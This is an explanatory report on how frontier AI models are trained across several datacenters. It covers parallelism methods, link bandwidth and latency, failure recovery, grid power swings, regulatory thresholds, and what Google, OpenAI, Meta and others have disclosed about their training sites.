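# Training frontier AI models across several datacenters and countries

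## What it means to train one model at several sites

Multi-site training means training a single AI model on chips in several separate datacenters, with one organisation coordinating the work. Developers of large language models used to train each model in one datacenter, because the chips have to exchange results continually and short cables make that easy. Some of the largest developers now use more than one datacenter for a single model, and Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, cite OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as examples. How far apart the datacenters can be depends on what the chips must send one another and how often, which depends on what happens in a single step of training.

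### One step of training

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, arranged in layers. Text enters the first layer as numbers, each layer combines its input with its own parameters and passes the result on, and the last layer produces a prediction. Training adjusts the parameters until the predictions are good. Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide to training on many chips, divides each round of adjustment into a forward pass, a backward pass and an update. In the forward pass, the chips run a batch of text through the model, and the developer's program measures how wrong the predictions are. In the backward pass, the chips work from the last layer to the first and calculate, for each parameter, how the error would change if that parameter rose slightly. Together, these figures make up the gradient. The update moves each parameter a little in the direction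 that lowers the error, and the next round starts with new text.

Batches typically contain 4 to 60 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Meta's Llama 3 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, is old but useful as an example because *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the layout of its training run in unusual detail. In most of the run's configurations, Meta used 16,384 GPUs, the processors that do most AI calculation, and batches of 16 million tokens. At the speed Meta reported, and using the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, each step took about six seconds. The full run needed close to a million steps.

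No single chip could hold a model of this size. Hugging Face calculates that training one takes at least 6,480 gigabytes of memory for the parameters, gradient and related bookkeeping, and each of Meta's GPUs had 80 gigabytes. So the developer has to divide both the model and the text among chips.

### Dividing the work among four chips

Suppose the model has four layers, the batch is eight sentences, and the developer has four chips.

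With data parallelism, each chip holds a full copy of the model and processes two of the sentences. Because the chips work on different text, they compute different gradients. For one parameter, they might get 3, 5, −2 and 2. An operation called all-reduce adds these up and returns the total, 8, to every chip. Each chip divides the total by four and changes its copy of the parameter by the same amount as the others, so the four copies stay identical. A common way to do the all-reduce is to arrange the chips in a ring. Each chip splits its gradient into quarters and sends one quarter to its neighbour, which adds its own figures and sends the sum on. After three hops, every chip holds one quarter of the finished total, and three more hops carry the finished quarters to all the chips. The same procedure works with whole datacenters in place of chips. In synchronous training, the next step starts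 only after the all-reduce has finished.

With pipeline parallelism, the first chip holds layer one, the second holds layer two, and so on. Each chip sends its results to the next in the forward pass, and gradients travel back through the chips in reverse order in the backward pass. If four chips process a batch of eight sentences all together, three of them are idle at any moment. Splitting the batch into smaller pieces reduces the idle time, because the first chip can start on the second sentence while the second chip handles the first. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives a formula for the ratio of idle time to working time, which in its simplest form is the number of stages (here, chips) minus one, divided by the number of pieces. With four stages, a single piece results in three hours of idleness for every hour of work, and eight pieces reduce that to three eighths of an hour.

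With four chips, tensor parallelism puts a quarter of every layer on each chip. All four chips process the same sentence at once, but each computes only part of a layer's result, so they must combine their parts before any of them can start the next layer.

### Bandwidth, latency and distance

Two properties of a link decide how much this traffic costs. Bandwidth is the number of bits the link carries per second, and latency is the time a signal takes to get to the other end. Chen, Kubicek and colleagues (2025), in *CrossPipe*, model the time for a message as the sum of the two effects: the latency, plus the size of the message divided by the bandwidth. A developer can buy more bandwidth by lighting more fibers. Latency has a floor, since light in glass covers a kilometre in about 5 microseconds, as the research organisation Epoch AI notes in *Could decentralized training solve AI's power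 problem?*

The gradient of Llama 3 405B, at two bytes per number, is about 810 gigabytes. According to Chen and colleagues, the best commercial hardware for campuses up to 40 kilometres apart carries 200 gigabits per second per port. One such port would need 32 seconds to send the gradient, five times as long as the training step itself, while latency would add at most 0.2 milliseconds. They measured a single connection between rented cloud machines in different regions at 1.4 to 5 gigabits per second, which would take more than twenty minutes to send the gradient. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) describes much faster links, of 16 to 48 petabits per second, between pairs of datacenter regions. At 16 petabits per second, sending the gradient takes 0.4 milliseconds, about as long as light needs to cover 80 kilometres of fiber, so with enough money spent on bandwidth, distance becomes the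 limit.

That limit slows some of the three forms of parallelism far more than others. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* (2025), analyses a simplified layer in which tensor parallelism needs two exchanges in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, each of which holds up the calculation. Llama 3 405B has 126 layers, which makes about 500 such exchanges for every piece of text. Between sites 1,000 kilometres apart, the signals for each piece would spend 2.5 seconds in the fiber even if bandwidth were unlimited. The signals for an all-reduce between the same two sites would spend about 10 milliseconds there, once per six-second step. Much of the all-reduce can also run in the background, because the backward pass finishes the last layer first and the chips can start adding up that layer's gradient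 while they calculate the others.

The volumes below are arithmetic from Llama 3's published dimensions, at two bytes per number, for a run split between two sites.

| Form | What crosses the split | How often | Volume each way per step | Usual place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tensor parallelism | Parts of every layer's result | About 500 times per piece of text | Over 100 terabytes | One server or rack |
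| Pipeline parallelism | Results at one boundary between layers | Twice per piece of text | About 0.5 terabytes | One building or campus |
| Data parallelism | The gradient | Once per step | About 0.8 terabytes | Between buildings and campuses |

Meta arranged the Llama 3 run in this order, with groups of eight GPUs in one server sharing each layer by tensor parallelism, sixteen such groups forming a pipeline, and 128 copies of the pipeline running side by side with data parallelism. Newer hardware has enlarged the innermost group. In Meta's Prometheus cluster in Ohio, 72 GPUs in a rack-scale unit act as one accelerator. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole cluster as hundreds of thousands of GPUs in several buildings working as a single machine. The industry now calls the network within a rack "scale-up", the network joining racks into a cluster "scale-out",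 and the network joining sites "scale-across". *OCP Summit 2026* (Sunkad and Baldonado, 2026) uses these terms for Meta's own equipment.

Bandwidth per chip usually falls at higher layers of the network. In Prometheus, the chips in a building can typically generate about four and a half times as much traffic as the layer joining the buildings can carry. Data parallelism tolerates this well, as How To Scale Your Model explains. Calculation time grows with the batch, but the size of the gradient depends only on the model, so a big enough batch always leaves time to send it. The minimum batch for each group of chips is the speed of one chip divided by its share of the outside network's bandwidth. For a Google TPU v5p chip, that is 446 trillion operations per second divided by 6.25 billion bytes per second, or about 71,000 tokens. If the outside bandwidth were four and a half times lower, the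 minimum would rise to about 320,000 tokens, still a small fraction of the 8 million that each of two equal sites would handle in a Llama-sized batch.

Over slow links, the order of the last two can flip. Chen and colleagues argue that pipeline parallelism is generally the better choice between datacenters, partly because Llama 3's gradient is about 24 times as large as the results that cross a pipeline boundary. But that ratio counts only one sequence of text per copy of the model, and each copy of Llama 3 processed sixteen per step, which reduces the ratio to about 1.5. Latency also slows pipelines in a way that it doesn't slow all-reduce, because the delays add up over the pieces. Chen and colleagues reordered the work and cut training time by up to 33.6% compared with conventional schedules that use the same memory. Pipelining still doesn't make up for a very poor connection, and *Bandwidth-Aware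 and Cost-Efficient Pipeline Parallel Scheduling in Geo-Distributed LLM Training* (2026) reports slowdowns of up to 24 times from congested links between regions. A developer with such links can use low-communication training, in which the sites work alone for many steps before combining their results.

### One coordinator or none

The same techniques also serve projects with no company in charge, but the terms for the two situations are inconsistent. Kryś and colleagues propose "distributed training" for runs over distant sites under a central coordinator, which is multi-site training, and "decentralised training" for runs on computers that a community contributes, with no central coordinator. Epoch AI, however, uses "decentralized" for entire runs that one company would control. The important difference is who coordinates the run. xAI trained Grok 3 at one site. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 at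 several sites but was still the only party involved. Many contributors trained INTELLECT-1, a model of about 10 billion parameters, using GPUs that sat on different continents and communicated over ordinary internet connections.

Kryś and colleagues found in 2025 that no training protocol had become fully decentralised, and that models from such efforts did worse on benchmarks than others of similar size. The difference between multi-site and fully decentralised training still matters a lot to regulators, because a multi-site run has a developer who knows the total amount of computation and whom they can require to report or order to stop. A fully decentralised run might have no such developer.

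### Why developers leave the single campus

Developers train one model at several sites mostly to get enough electricity. Epoch AI and the electricity research institute EPRI forecast that the power demand of the largest training runs would grow by a factor of 2.2 to 2.9 a year and reach 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030. Single sites are well short of that. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the largest in operation in November 2026 was the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computing hardware, followed by Colossus 2 with 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene with 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. The largest planned site, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028. Epoch AI expects about four in five of these estimates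 to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Even if Fairwater's capacity were 1.4 times the estimate, it would be below the 4 gigawatts at the low end of the 2030 forecast.

Getting a grid connection takes longer than building a datacenter. The largest AI datacenters go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, but requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the US grid take over 55 months. Utilities also hesitate to build transmission lines for a single large customer that may be gone in ten years. Several smaller connections in different grid regions are easier to get, and datacenters linked across sites are already on the market. In October 2026, WhiteFibre began selling two datacenters 83 kilometres apart as one cluster. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) links the product to limits on power,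 land and permits at single sites.

Epoch AI expects developers to keep preferring a single campus wherever they can get one, and by its figures, the computing capacity of the largest site at any given time has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Long links between sites add points of failure and involve more permitting authorities, and some future training method might need closer contact between chips than those links allow. Splitting a project doesn't always avoid the rules for large facilities, either. Lorica (2026), in *There's a catch with smaller AI data centers*, cites a newly approved rule in parts of the eastern United States that counts related facilities within a mile of each other as one once their total demand reaches 50 megawatts.

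### What a threshold counts

Regulators who want to single out the largest training runs can measure either the computation a run uses or the capacity of the site where it happens, and splitting a run between sites changes only the second. FLOP counts the arithmetic operations in a whole run, while FLOP/s counts the operations a machine can do each second. Llama 3 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Meta's 16,384 GPUs, at about 400 trillion operations per second each, delivered 6.6 × 10^18 FLOP/s, a rate at which the run would last about 67 days. If Meta had divided the GPUs equally between two sites, each site would have delivered half as many FLOP/s, but the model would still have taken 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A model-based threshold is a legal trigger set by that total, so splitting the run doesn't affect it. A facility-based threshold is a trigger set by the size or speed of a computing cluster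 or datacenter, and a split can bring each site below it. Kryś and colleagues use the term "compute structuring" for deliberately dividing a run among several cloud providers to avoid oversight. They think that monitoring the volume and destinations of traffic might reveal it, but that this will be hard unless the providers share information.

Whether this matters in practice depends on how far apart the sites of a single run can be before exchanging results slows it too much. It also depends on whether spreading a run over sites, cloud providers or countries changes the developer's legal duties or only makes them harder to enforce.

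## Google's Gemini models

Google trained Gemini Ultra, the largest of its first Gemini models, in several datacenters. It announced the model in December 2023, more than a year before OpenAI released GPT-4.5. The technical report by Google's Gemini Team, *Gemini* (2023), has about a page on the hardware, which states that the chips were in "multiple datacenters" and that the training was synchronous, with all the datacenters in step. Google was therefore using synchronous training across datacenters in production by 2023.

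Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, told the trade publication DCD that Google had trained Gemini using "multiple sites, and multiple clusters within those sites" but wouldn't say how many. Google's previous flagship model, PaLM 2, was trained at a single facility, according to DCD. Kurian said that Google switched to several sites because this protects a training run if one site has power problems, and because together the sites have space and electricity for more chips.

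### How the Gemini Ultra run worked

Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs (tensor processing units). For Gemini Ultra it used the TPUv4, which it installs in "superpods" of 4,096 chips. A superpod consists of 64 cubes, each with 64 chips arranged four by four by four, and an optical switch joins the cubes. Tiny mirrors in the switch steer light from one port to another, which avoids the delay and cost of converting the signals to electricity and back. Google can rearrange the cubes into a different grid in about ten seconds by changing the light paths. Each chip links directly to six neighbours, and chips at one edge of the grid connect to those at the opposite edge. Google kept a few cubes in each superpod as spares so that it could replace a faulty cube without moving hardware.

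In each training step, Google gave each superpod its own share of the batch. Within each superpod, it used model parallelism (splitting a model among chips, as in tensor and pipeline parallelism), so the heavy traffic this causes stayed on the short links between chips. Between superpods, it used data parallelism, summing the gradients over its networks within and between datacenters.

Some of the adding up ran while the chips were still calculating. Google's compiler, which translates the researchers' program into instructions for the chips, scheduled the exchanges in advance to make this overlap as large as possible. A single Python program directed the entire Gemini Ultra run through a Google system called Pathways.

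Google describes its networks' latency and bandwidth as "sufficient" for synchronous training, but its Gemini report gives no figures for either. The report also omits the number of superpods, the parameter count and the batch size, so outsiders can't calculate how long the links between the datacenters could have been.

Google has published more of the numbers for a smaller run with the same structure. *Gemma* (2024), its report on a family of small open models, describes training Gemma 7B on 16 pods of 256 chips each. Each group of 16 chips shared one copy of the model, so there were 16 copies per pod and 256 in total. The pods combined their gradients over the datacenter network. If the copies in a pod add up their gradients first, only one total per pod has to cross that slower network instead of 16 gradients. Google used only data parallelism between Gemini Ultra's superpods, so each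 superpod must have held at least one complete copy of the model and may have held several.

### Recovering from failures

Synchronous training is fragile because all the chips depend on one another. *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, points out that a single chip running 10% slow delays the whole run by 10%. With conventional software, one failed GPU out of 100,000 forces all the others to restart from the last saved copy of the model. Failures also become more frequent as the number of chips grows. If each chip failed once in ten years on average, a superpod of 4,096 chips would have a failure about every 21 hours, and ten superpods would have one about every two hours.

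Developers usually protect a run by saving the parameters to disk at intervals. After a failure, the chips load the last saved version and repeat every step since then. Google concluded that this would waste too much time at the scale of Gemini Ultra, so it kept spare copies of the model's state in the chips' memory instead. When a machine failed, the system recovered from an intact copy. These copies may also explain how using several sites gave the protection that Kurian mentioned, because superpods elsewhere would still have the current parameters if one site lost power. However, the report doesn't describe the loss of a whole site.

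Google measures the benefit as "goodput", which *Gemini* defines as the time spent computing useful new steps divided by the job's total time. (DCD defines it as a measure of network traffic, which is the word's older meaning.) Goodput for the largest training job rose from 85% to 97%. In a 100-day run, that would cut the lost time from 15 days to 3.

A spare copy of the model only helps if there are working chips to load it onto. Google made progress on this problem between Gemini 1.5, which Kryś and colleagues list among the models trained in more than one datacenter, and Gemini 2.5. The Gemini Team's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes synchronous data parallelism over several pods of 8,960 newer TPUv5p chips, again in "multiple datacenters". When some of the chips fail, the system now drops the group they belong to, called a slice, and continues with the rest. Data parallelism makes this possible,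 because the remaining slices still hold the whole model. Each interruption costs tens of seconds, whereas without this feature the system would wait ten minutes or more for healthy machines. Until the failed slice is back, the run continues at about 97% of its normal speed. (This 97% has nothing to do with the goodput of Gemini Ultra.)

Hardware failures interrupted the Gemini 2.5 run several times an hour. The chips were computing 93.4% of the time. About half of the remaining time was spent dropping and restoring slices, and the other half on rare cases where that method failed. Dropping and restoring slices took about two minutes per hour, enough for four 30-second interruptions. Four ten-minute waits would have stopped the run for 40 minutes of every hour. Synchronous training at this scale may therefore depend as much on fast recovery as on fast links.

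Some faults are harder to notice because the chip keeps running. In silent data corruption, a chip produces a wrong number without any error message. The all-reduce then adds that number to the total and sends the result to every site. All the copies of the model change in the same wrong way, so comparing them afterwards wouldn't reveal the fault. Some of these errors cause a sudden jump in gradient size, but as Patel and colleagues note, others don't, and badly chosen training settings can cause similar jumps.

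Google expected silent data corruption to affect Gemini Ultra's training every week or two. An early version of its report listed cosmic rays among the causes of machine failures, but DCD noticed that Google later removed the mention. Radiation is a plausible cause. DCD cites researcher Andrew Keller's estimate that radiation would silently corrupt data once every half a day to 11 days in a Denver datacenter with 100,000 programmable chips of another type.

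Google's main defence was to make its system deterministic, so that repeating a step with the same data gives exactly the same result. If the results differ, the hardware is at fault. Google also scanned idle machines for faults and kept replacements ready. On its earlier large runs, finding the faulty machine could still take many hours, and Google then had to repeat all the steps that might be corrupt. In the Gemini 2.5 run, the system repeated any suspicious step at once. It also compared checksums, short numbers calculated from each chip's intermediate results, to locate the source of an error. This reduced the search to a few minutes.

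The system repeated about 0.25% of steps for this reason, and 6% of those repeats exposed a real hardware fault, which works out to about one step in 6,700. If the steps took six seconds, as in Meta's Llama 3 run, there would have been about two real corruptions a day, far more than Google had expected for Gemini Ultra. More chips or better detection could explain the difference.

The figures for the two generations aren't directly comparable, because the 93.4% for Gemini 2.5 includes repeated work. About 4.5% of the steps were replays or rollbacks that Google made while debugging the model. Without them, new steps took up about 89% of the time, which is closer to what Google meant by goodput in 2023. Gemini 2.5 therefore seems to have used its training time less efficiently than Gemini Ultra, which had a goodput of 97%. But Google may not have counted this kind of debugging in the earlier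 figure, and the newer system had to handle failures several times an hour. The paper *Gemini 2.5* compares recovery methods with those used for Gemini 1.5 but doesn't give the older model's share of useful time. Google Cloud's product page *AI Hypercomputer* advertises goodput of "up to 97%" for the current TPU 8t chip, but this is a best case, not a measurement from a Gemini run.

### Gemini 3 and Gemini 4

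Google describes the hardware for Gemini 3 much more vaguely. The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, from November 2025, states that Google used TPUs and that training can run on multiple TPU devices, which would also be true of a run in one building. Patel and colleagues wrote a year earlier that developers had effectively stopped publishing their methods for handling failures because they had become so valuable. Google's detailed account of Gemini 2.5 was an exception.

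9to5Google's *What Google has teased about Gemini 4* (2026) quotes Google calling Gemini 4 its "most ambitious pre-training run yet". Pre-training is the long first phase, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text and other data. In October 2026, Google published a model card for Gemini 4 Argon along with the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which mostly covers misuse, safeguards and loss of control.

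According to *Introducing Virgo Network, Google’s scale-out AI data center fabric* (Siman-Tov and Singh, 2026), training now needs more power and space than a single datacenter has, and Google uses Jupiter, its older datacenter network, to connect several sites for very large runs. The new Virgo network connects the chips inside each datacenter. Google can now connect 134,000 TPU 8t chips in one datacenter and more than a million across several sites in a single training cluster, according to *What’s next in Google AI infrastructure* (Vahdat and Lohmeyer, 2026). A million chips would need at least eight datacenters of that size.

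In both posts, Google describes what the equipment can do but does not report where it trained Gemini 4. It probably used several sites, given that it says very large runs need them and that this was its most ambitious run. This is an inference, but Google has said explicitly that it used several sites for Gemini Ultra and Gemini 2.5.

### How far apart the datacenters were

Neither technical report gives the distance between the datacenters, so "multiple datacenters" could mean several buildings on one campus or sites in different parts of the country. Epoch AI describes the Gemini 2.5 run as split across "multiple, nearby datacenter buildings", but "nearby" is Epoch AI's word, not Google's. For Gemini Ultra, Kurian's statement about "multiple sites" is better evidence that the datacenters were some distance apart. The aim of surviving power problems also suggests the sites didn't all share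 one power supply.

Patel and colleagues give the most specific outside account of where Google could run such training. Using SemiAnalysis's own database of more than 5,000 datacenters, they identify two main groups of Google sites. The first, in Iowa and Nebraska, has three sites about 15 miles (24 kilometres) from one another around Council Bluffs and Omaha, and a fourth about 50 miles (80 kilometres) away in Lincoln. Google was upgrading all four sites except Council Bluffs with fast fiber links. The second group has three campuses around Columbus, Ohio. In September 2024, Patel and colleagues expected the Ohio group to reach a gigawatt by the end of 2025 and the Iowa and Nebraska group to do so by 2026. Either group would then have about as much power as the largest single AI site operating in November 2026.

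This account shows that Google had a practical way to train across campuses without very long links. The delay over 80 kilometres of fiber is a tiny part of a step that lasts several seconds. But the power figures for 2025 and 2026 were forecasts, and they don't connect any Gemini model to a particular site. The figures include fourth- and fifth-generation TPUs at New Albany, near Columbus, and Google used those generations for Gemini Ultra and Gemini 2.5. Google could therefore have trained these models in Ohio, but it could have had the same chips elsewhere.

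It is also unclear whether Google has ever combined the two groups for a single Gemini run. Patel and colleagues wrote only that Google "could" connect them. Google Cloud has since stated that AI's growth requires it to spread AI workloads "across multiple campuses over a WAN", or wide area network. Those workloads might include answering users' questions as well as training, so the statement doesn't show that Google has trained Gemini across both groups. The speed of light doesn't rule out such a run, since the roughly 1,100 kilometres between Omaha and Columbus would add only about 11 milliseconds to each all-reduce.

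The disclosures therefore don't establish whether the datacenters were in different regions. They are consistent with training across sites half an hour's drive apart or across half a dozen states. Even nearby sites can be in different legal jurisdictions. For example, Council Bluffs, Iowa, is across the Missouri River from Omaha, Nebraska.

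## OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and what other developers have disclosed

Most of what is public about how OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 comes from *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a recorded discussion that OpenAI published in April 2025. In it, chief executive Sam Altman talks with three people who built the model: Alex Paino, who led the machine learning work; Amin Tootoonchian, the chief system architect; and Daniel Selsam, who worked on getting models to learn more from limited data. OpenAI had released the model, its largest at the time, on 27 February. The only sentence on hardware in the launch post, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), mentions "Microsoft Azure AI supercomputers", which suggests more than one machine but doesn't prove it. A few days after the launch, TechTalks' *Was GPT-4.5 a failure?* (2025) reported that OpenAI had spread the training over several datacenters to finish it on time.

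### Training on several clusters

Tootoonchian said that OpenAI moved to multi-cluster training because it had to use more computing power than before, which "was not available as part of one cluster". OpenAI had known since the project began about two years earlier that a big new cluster was coming, according to *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, Deciphr AI's machine-made summary of the recording. Presumably even the new cluster was too small for the run by itself.

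A cluster is a group of chips on one fast network, and two clusters can be in neighbouring buildings or on opposite sides of a country. Kryś and colleagues note that the exact distances between the GPT-4.5 datacenters aren't public. The distances for Google's Gemini models aren't public either.

Tootoonchian also said that OpenAI couldn't have trained GPT-4.5 on exactly the same system as GPT-4, and that its "approach to state management changed". The state of a run is everything the chips need to continue from a given step, including the parameters, the running averages of earlier gradients that guide each update, and the current position in the training data. In synchronous training, all the clusters need the same version of the state at the same step. A cluster that returns after a failure may have to fetch the current version from another cluster over a slower link. For a model like Llama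 3 405B, the state is several terabytes, which would take a few minutes to send through one 200-gigabit-per-second port.

Tootoonchian said that the number and variety of failures grow with the number of GPUs. Failure rates were high early in the GPT-4.5 run because the hardware was new and the team hadn't yet learned its typical faults, but they fell a lot later. At one point, OpenAI's status tracker showed an estimated two years or so to completion, before fixes brought the estimate down to something more practical.

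One fault caused a crash only about once in every hundred or thousand steps, which Tootoonchian said would have been easy to dismiss. In a run of a million steps, like that of Llama 3 405B, even the lower rate would mean a thousand crashes. The engineers had several open problems whose symptoms seemed different, and they voted on the likely causes. The actual cause, which got the fewest votes, was a bug in the function that adds up numbers in PyTorch, the open-source library OpenAI was using. The bug affected code that most users never reach. Fixing it solved all the problems.

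Tootoonchian thought GPT-4.5 was near the limit of what OpenAI's earlier system could handle. For the next tenfold increase in scale, Tootoonchian most wanted better fault tolerance, including a network that works around its own faults without involving the training program.

According to *Inside OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Pre-Training* (2025), the group also discussed whether anyone would ever do a synchronous training run on 10 million GPUs. Paino expected some kind of training run to reach this size but thought it might not resemble today's pre-training. Tootoonchian called it "semi-synchronous", and Selsam imagined something more decentralised. Semi-synchronous training usually means that chips within a group stay in step, while the groups exchange results less often or with a delay.

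A run of that size would almost certainly need many sites. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta cluster with about 83,000 NVIDIA GB200 GPUs and 150 megawatts of power, or 1.8 kilowatts per GPU. At that rate, 10 million GPUs would need 18 gigawatts, about eight times the planned capacity of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin.

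### Power swings on a shared grid

Electricity gives developers another reason to loosen the synchronisation. Engineers from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA write in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025) that the machines in one training job can fill most of a datacenter "or even multiple datacenters in the same grid". They don't link this to a particular model, but five of the six OpenAI co-authors are also credited in the GPT-4.5 launch post, so they may have had that run in mind.

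Two sites on "the same grid" could be more than a thousand kilometres apart and in different countries, since the grid of eastern North America extends from Florida into Canada.

The paper is mainly about how power demand changes when so many chips work in step. GPUs draw close to their maximum power while they calculate. When they stop to exchange gradients or save the state, their power can drop almost to the idle level, and it rises again when they resume. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) gives figures for NVIDIA's H100 GPU, which draws 700 watts at full power and about 100 when idle. With 10% lost in the power supply, each GPU's demand on the grid changes by 667 watts. For 100,000 GPUs, demand rises and falls by 66.7 megawatts, or about a twelfth of San Diego's average demand, every few seconds. Real swings are smaller if much of the communication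 happens during calculation.

Power plants can't adjust to changes this fast. According to NVIDIA, they take between one and 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand, and a sudden drop leaves them producing more electricity than is being used. A failure that halts a synchronous run could cause such a drop at all its sites at once.

Regular swings in power demand are also risky because grids have natural frequencies, and small pushes at those frequencies can build up a large oscillation. In the training job that Choukse and colleagues measured, most of the energy in the swings was between 0.2 and 3 hertz (cycles per second). Long transmission lines resonate below 1 hertz and neighbouring power plants at about 1 to 2.5 hertz. Turbine shafts resonate from about 7 hertz upwards, and prolonged resonance can damage or break them. A training run with six-second steps would repeat at about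 0.17 hertz, which is in the range of the long transmission lines.

In January 2019, an unstable power plant in Florida set off a growing oscillation in the grid that ended only when the plant went out of service. The plant's output swung by about 200 megawatts. Based on the H100 figures, 300,000 GPUs running in step could produce swings of that size. The 2019 event did no serious harm, but Choukse and colleagues warn that a much larger load could have worse consequences.

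If a developer splits a run equally between two campuses, the power swing at each campus is half as large. But if both campuses are on the same grid and their chips work in step, the total swing on that grid is the same as with one campus. Putting the campuses on separate grids would divide the swing between the grids.

Choukse and colleagues compare several remedies. Their Firefly software gives the GPUs dummy calculations during the pauses, which slows training by less than 5% but wastes electricity. The GB200 has a built-in setting that keeps its power from falling below a chosen level. A simulated run with that level at 90% of maximum power used 10.5% more energy. Batteries in the racks would waste no energy, because they could charge during the pauses and discharge during calculation, but they cost more to install. Choukse and colleagues recommend combining batteries with smoothing on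 the GPUs. They also call for research into less synchronous training, but acknowledge that existing asynchronous methods can make models less accurate.

Meta chose dummy calculations that run all the time but yield the chip when the real work needs it. Ardestani and colleagues measured a slowdown of less than 3%. They also had to deal with uneven power supply, because in synchronous training a single GPU with a lower power limit slows all the others. In a run over several campuses, a power shortage at one would likewise slow the rest.

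### Later OpenAI models and other developers

GPT-4.5 needed several clusters, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have needed several sites for every model since. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 very likely took less computation, because OpenAI had found that it could gain more from post-training, the shorter phase after pre-training, on a smaller model. According to the website CalcSnippets, OpenAI said that it trained GPT-5.5 at its Abilene site in Texas. If this second-hand report is right, a single new site was enough for that model.

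OpenAI has also published the design of MRC, a network protocol for its largest training clusters. It uses MRC at Abilene and at Microsoft's Fairwater sites, and has trained several models with it. OpenAI could have trained one model at Abilene and another at Fairwater, so its use of the same protocol at both doesn't mean that it has used them together for one run.

Meta has given more detail about training across buildings. The 83,000-GPU cluster that Ardestani and colleagues describe spans five buildings in one region, and a single network for exchanging training data connects all the GPUs. The network uses 8 to 9% of the cluster's power. Meta planned the cluster for pre-training jobs that use every GPU. It gave each GPU twice the network bandwidth of NVIDIA's standard design because it expected the cluster to become part of a one-gigawatt cluster, which may be Prometheus. When Meta tested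 its dummy calculations on a "region-scale training cluster", the power pulses from training disappeared. Meta has therefore run synchronous training across a whole region, though Ardestani and colleagues don't link the test to a named model.

Meta's links between pairs of regions would be fast enough to train one model across both. However, *Datacenter-as-a-Computer (DaaC) and the Path to Global-DaaC for LLM Training*, a blog post by the cloud company Verda, describes Meta's scheduling system, MAST, as placing each job entirely in one region. If Meta still works this way, the links between regions carry other traffic, such as training data being sent to the region where a job will run.

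For Anthropic, the evidence of training on several campuses comes from analysts. SemiAnalysis wrote in September 2024 that Anthropic, like Google and OpenAI, was already carrying out plans to expand training from one site to several campuses. This doesn't establish how Anthropic trained any particular Claude model. Since then, Amazon's Project Rainier has given Anthropic a very large amount of computing power at one site in New Carlisle, Indiana. Vladimir_Nesov, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, calculated from a SemiAnalysis estimate that 200,000 of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips need about 150 megawatts. At that rate, the 1,037 megawatts at New Carlisle would be enough for well over a million chips.

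xAI has also concentrated its chips, first at the site where it trained Grok 3 and more recently at Colossus 2. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, an analysis for Epoch AI, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's every month, and expected Colossus 2 to more than double that by the end of 2026. With so much capacity at one site, xAI has less reason to link distant ones.

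Only the first row of the table describes a named model that its developer trained on several clusters. The other rows describe unnamed jobs, training at one site, plans, or equipment that could support a joint training run.

| Developer | Model or site | What is stated | Distance | Kind of source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | One cluster was too small, so OpenAI used several | Not public | Recorded discussion with OpenAI staff |
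| OpenAI, with Microsoft | Unnamed jobs | One job can fill several datacenters | Same grid | Engineering paper by Choukse and colleagues |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | OpenAI trained it at Abilene | One site | Second-hand report by CalcSnippets |
| OpenAI | Abilene and Fairwater | Both use MRC, which has helped train several models | Different states | Technical post by OpenAI |
| Meta | Cluster of 83,000 GPUs | Five buildings share one training network | One region | Engineering paper by Ardestani and colleagues |
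| Meta | Prometheus | Several buildings work as one machine, and fast links join pairs of regions | Within and between regions | Meta's engineering posts |
| Anthropic | Unnamed models | Anthropic was extending training to several campuses in 2024 | Several campuses | Outside analysis by SemiAnalysis |
| Anthropic, with Amazon | New Carlisle (Project Rainier) | The site has about 1,037 megawatts for computing | One site | Outside estimate by Epoch AI |
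| xAI | Colossus 2 | The site should manage more than 46 GPT-4-sized runs a month by the end of 2026 | One site | Outside forecast by Lee |

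## Microsoft's Fairwater sites and the fiber between them

Microsoft has two large AI sites called Fairwater, one in Wisconsin and one near Atlanta, and has joined them with a private fiber network it calls the AI WAN (wide area network). Google and OpenAI haven't disclosed where their multi-site runs took place, but the Fairwater locations are public, so we can work out how the distance between them would affect a training run.

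### The two sites

The Atlanta site began operating in October 2025, according to Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*. The datacenter company QTS built it in Fayetteville, Georgia, with Microsoft as the tenant. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* estimates that the site has 636 megawatts of power for computing hardware. Each rack of 72 GPUs draws about 140 kilowatts, according to Microsoft's *Infinite scale*. At that rate, 636 megawatts could power about 330,000 GPUs.

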